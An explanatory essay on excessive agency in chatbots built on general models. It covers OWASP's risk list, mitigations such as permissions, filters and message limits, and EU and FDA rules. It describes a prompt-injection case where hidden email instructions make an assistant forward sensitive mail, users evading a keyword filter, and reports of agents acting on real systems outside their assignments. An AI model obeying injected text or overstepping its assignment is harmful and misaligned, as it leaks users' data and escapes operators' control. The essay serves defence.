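Suppose the restaurant chain's model can write database commands, as most general models can. In one version of the product, the model receives a customer's message and returns a list of dishes, and ordinary software rejects anything that isn't on the menu. If a customer persuades the model to write a command that sets every price to zero, the customer gets an error message and the prices don't change.

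Now suppose a developer connects the model directly to the order database so that it can understand "same as last time". The developer is in a hurry and uses an account that can change records as well as read them. The same command now makes everyone's lunch free, and another could display strangers' home addresses, even though the model hasn't changed. A model that could only fill in an order form would have been much less dangerous even with this access, so the harm requires both the skill and the access.

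We can also compare the two in money. If the bot handles n conversations a day, a fraction p of them end in a harmful action, and each such action costs L on average, the expected daily loss is

n × p × L.

With 50,000 conversations a day and one failure in 100,000, the chain can expect one failure every two days. If the worst the bot can do is give away a $15 meal, this costs $7.50 a day. If it can send refunds of up to $2,000 to any card, and someone who fools it will ask for the maximum, the cost rises to $1,000 a day. To get back to $7.50, the chain could either improve the model until failures are about 133 times rarer or limit refunds to $15.

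Being able to make statements to customers on a company's behalf can also count as access. The Chevrolet bot could agree to a sale but couldn't transfer a car, so the dealership was able to ignore the agreement. But when Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that wasn't available, the airline failed to persuade a small-claims tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, according to CX Foundation. The chatbot needed no unusual skill or connection to the booking system to make that promise.

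A system's tendencies are what it usually does with its skills and access. Some bad tendencies have little to do with surplus capability. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its mother without being asked. According to CX Foundation, Woolworths traced this to lines that people had added to make Olive more personable, and removed them. DPD's parcel chatbot did have a skill its job didn't need, writing verse, and it used that skill too readily. When a customer who had failed to reach a human asked it to, it swore and wrote a poem about how bad the company was.

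Agents raise a more serious worry, because they choose many of their own steps. An agent told to clear a backlog of complaints could do so by answering them or by deleting them. A more capable agent can find more ways to complete a task, including ones its operators didn't intend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had acted on real systems outside their assignments.

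A company can measure what a model is allowed to do much more easily than how it tends to behave. An engineer can list every table an account may change, but nobody can list every situation in which a model will behave badly. This is a good reason to start with permissions even when a model has behaved well in tests.

### Excessive agency

Security specialists use the term "excessive agency" for giving a language model too much room to act. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated outputs cause damage. The definition applies whether the model invented a fact, misread an ambiguous request or followed instructions that an attacker planted.

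The entry traces the weakness to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Functionality here means the tools that developers connect to a model, not the skills the model already has. A developer who wants a model to read documents may install a tool that can also edit and delete them. A tool that was tried during development and then abandoned may still be available to the model. Permissions are excessive when a tool logs in with a powerful account, such as one that can open every user's files when the job concerns only one user. Autonomy is excessive when a system takes a serious action, such as deleting documents, without checking with anyone.

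One of OWASP's examples is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but its mail tool can also send them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it. The developer could have prevented this without making the model less capable, by using a tool that only reads mail, using a login that only allows reading, or having the user press "send" on every message.

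Excessive agency rose from sixth on the 2025 list to third on the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions) and the disclosure of sensitive information. The 2025 ranking reflected what practitioners were seeing, and OWASP (2026) also tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents. A co-founder of Zenity, a security company supporting the project, said experts and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. His company sells protection for AI agents, and the ranking doesn't measure how often such failures happen or how much they cost. But the rise makes sense, because many firms are giving their models tools for the first time.

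By this standard, Pepper's coding was not excessive agency if the bot could only write the code and not run it. A much weaker model with full control of the payment system would have excessive agency.

### What operators can do about it

The simplest measure is a hidden instruction in the prompt telling the model to discuss only the menu and orders. Someone can write this in an afternoon, but using it adds to the restaurant chain's bill. If it takes up 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each order, it makes up a quarter of that bill, or $125 a day, before any discount for repeated text.

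Instructions work well with customers who only want to order lunch, but they are less reliable against someone who wants something else, because the model has to interpret the instructions and the customer's message together. Fast Company notes that language models respond flexibly to human language, so a company can hardly anticipate every phrase a determined user might try. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* summarises the 2026 list's advice that developers should assume users may discover hidden instructions, and should not make those instructions the only control over what a system is allowed to do.

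A topic filter is a separate program that checks messages before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the customer. Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, recommended something like this when he told CX Foundation that companies should enforce a bot's scope "at the product level, not just in the prompt". But filters can be crude. Redditors worked out that Amazon's Rufus used a simple keyword filter, and users got past it.

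A strict filter errs the other way and blocks real customers. Suppose that 50 of the chain's 50,000 daily conversations are attempts to get free programming help. Even a filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly stops only 1% of genuine orders would block about 48 programmers and 500 customers. Many of the 500 would have unusual requests, such as the parent's question about sesame, and the chain paid for a capable model to understand requests like these. In 2025 Virgin Money's chatbot treated the word "virgin" as offensive, possibly because of a filter of this kind.

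Some companies instead restrict their bot to a set of approved answers. This can take a lot of work if the answers aren't ready. One bank's customer service library held 15,000 articles that were unusable in practice, and the bank took 50 of its best service staff off their normal work for three months to rewrite them.

Narrow permissions are more dependable because they don't rely on the model's judgement. A bot that recommends products, for instance, only needs to read the product table. OWASP advises developers to leave out any tool or function the job doesn't need, and to avoid open-ended tools such as one that runs any command. If a model has to save its output, a tool that can only write one kind of file is safer than one that runs any command. The database itself should also check whether the customer may see a record, so that it blocks an improper request even if someone has persuaded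 the model to make it.

Each restriction takes some engineering and makes the bot less useful. A bot that can't issue refunds has to pass refund requests to a person. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends human approval for every high-impact action. If 2% of the chain's orders needed approval and each approval took 30 seconds, staff would spend more than eight hours a day on it. They might also get into the habit of clicking "yes", as people do with software that shows too many prompts. But leaving out unnecessary tools can improve a bot's ordinary work. Li and colleagues found that general models did better when they had only the tools for the job.

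Instructions, filters and permissions don't change the model's parameters. An instruction changes the text the model receives, a filter blocks some messages, and a permission determines what happens to the model's output. The model can still write Python with all three in place. If an update breaks the filter, or an engineer reuses the model in another product without it, the skill is immediately available again.

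Limits on use don't remove the skill either, but they are easy to add and would have made ChipotlAI Max much less appealing. Hardly anyone needs 200 messages to order a burrito, so a daily message limit for each customer would bother almost nobody ordering food but would make the bot useless as a programming assistant. OWASP treats such limits, along with keeping records of what a system does, as ways to reduce damage rather than prevent it.

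Switching to a smaller model removes some of the surplus and makes the bot cheaper to run, but the bot may make more mistakes on rare and difficult orders, which are the main reason to use a capable model. Even a small general model can often write a simple program. The other ways to take skills out of a model are unlearning and pruning, but neither yet produces a bot that reliably understands a restaurant's customers and can do nothing else.

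How many safeguards are worthwhile depends on what the system can access. A single restaurant whose bot only fills in an order form could reasonably settle for instructions and a message limit. If the bot can read customer records or spend money, its permissions need careful work before anyone tries to block off-topic requests such as poems.

### How the law treats a general model in a narrow product

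Chipotle's terms of use forbid customers to alter its services except as the services' "intended purpose" requires. Lawyers who spoke to Wright thought using Pepper for code was probably not criminal hacking, since the bot was free to the public and nobody had guessed a password. One compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket. They saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's public invitation to do the same with other companies' bots. Dezendorf said it was "definitely not legal".

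Regulators also rely on the idea of an intended purpose, though they apply it to the company rather than the customer. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. That purpose largely determines how strict the rules are. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing between job applicants and judging loan applications, but not taking food orders.

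Being able to assess job applicants therefore doesn't make a restaurant bot high-risk. If the chain began using the bot to choose its cooks, it would be changing the bot's purpose, and the Act would give the chain the duties of a high-risk system's provider. Those duties, which have been slow to take effect, include considering reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of an ordinary ordering bot has no such duty under the Act, and mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine.

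The Act partly covers this surplus through separate rules for general-purpose models. It defines these as models that show significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however their makers sell them. Makers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data, and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

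European law therefore places rules about a model's breadth mostly on its developer, and rules about its purpose on whoever uses it. This division is sensible, since a restaurant can't test a rented model for knowledge of virology. But it leaves a gap for problems that come from combining a broad model with a particular use. The developer doesn't know which database the restaurant has connected the model to, and the restaurant may not know which of the model's skills make that connection dangerous. Data protection and consumer law cover some of the resulting harm, usually after it has happened.

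The United States regulates medical devices in a similar way. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, among other medical purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this intent mainly from the maker's claims in labels and advertising. A general chatbot isn't a device just because it can discuss a rash. If a company advertised an app built on the same model as a way to diagnose skin cancer, the company would normally need the FDA's permission.

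A company can get such permission for a narrow use of a broader model. Aidoc, which makes software for radiologists, announced in 2025 that the FDA had cleared its tool for flagging scans with possible rib fractures. The tool is built on Aidoc's own foundation model for medical images, but the clearance covers only rib fractures. If the model can also recognise a damaged spleen, Aidoc still can't sell it for that use without showing that it works. Because the model is far narrower than a chatbot, the example doesn't show how the FDA would treat an open text box in a medical device.

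Rules based on a system's purpose spare regulators from listing everything a model can do, which nobody knows how to do. They work less well when users ignore the stated purpose. For example, people ask general chatbots about their symptoms every day, whatever the terms of use say about medical advice.

### When nobody uses the surplus

Most customers of a restaurant bot will never ask it to write Python. The viral cases come from a few curious people among a very large number who only wanted to order food. Pepper had been taking orders for almost six years before its coding attracted attention, though it may not have used a language model for all of that time. Companies don't seem to publish how many off-topic requests their bots receive, so there is little evidence of how common these requests are.

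There is more evidence about general chatbots, whose users can ask for anything. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.1 million sampled conversations. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, looking for information, and writing. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, although it was one of the model's strongest and most heavily advertised skills. The sample understates how much people use language models for code, because it came from consumer accounts and many programmers use other products.

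People also leave much of a system's capability unused. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of those on its basic paid plan had been using its reasoning models on a given day. After the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically, those shares rose to 7% and 24%. Much of the capability had gone unused because people had to select a reasoning model from a menu.

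None of these figures measures the fraction of a model's ability that its users draw on. Calculating that would require a complete list of what the model can do and a way to count skills, such as deciding whether writing sonnets is one skill or several. A simple request can also depend on more ability than it seems to, as the order about sesame did.

If the extra capability goes unused, the main drawback is that each request costs more, which hardly matters to a single restaurant but adds up for a large chain. Customers may also wait slightly longer for a larger model to answer.

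The company may also pay for safeguards, even if no user ever tests them. Jacobs advises companies to try strange requests on their bots both before and after launch. A broad model gives testers more to try, and they can never try everything. This expense depends mainly on the product around the model. The letter-sorting software described earlier, for example, would have little need for a filter to block poetry.

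An unused skill can also become a problem later without any change to the model. Companies tend to give a bot more access once it has worked well. A chain might install one to take orders, let it look up past purchases the next year, and then allow it to issue refunds so customers don't have to wait for a person. The engineers who approve each small step may think only about the new task. But the bot still has all the skills it had when it could only fill in a form, and ones that were harmless then could become harmful once it can move money. The chain would therefore have to repeat its security checks each time it added a permission.
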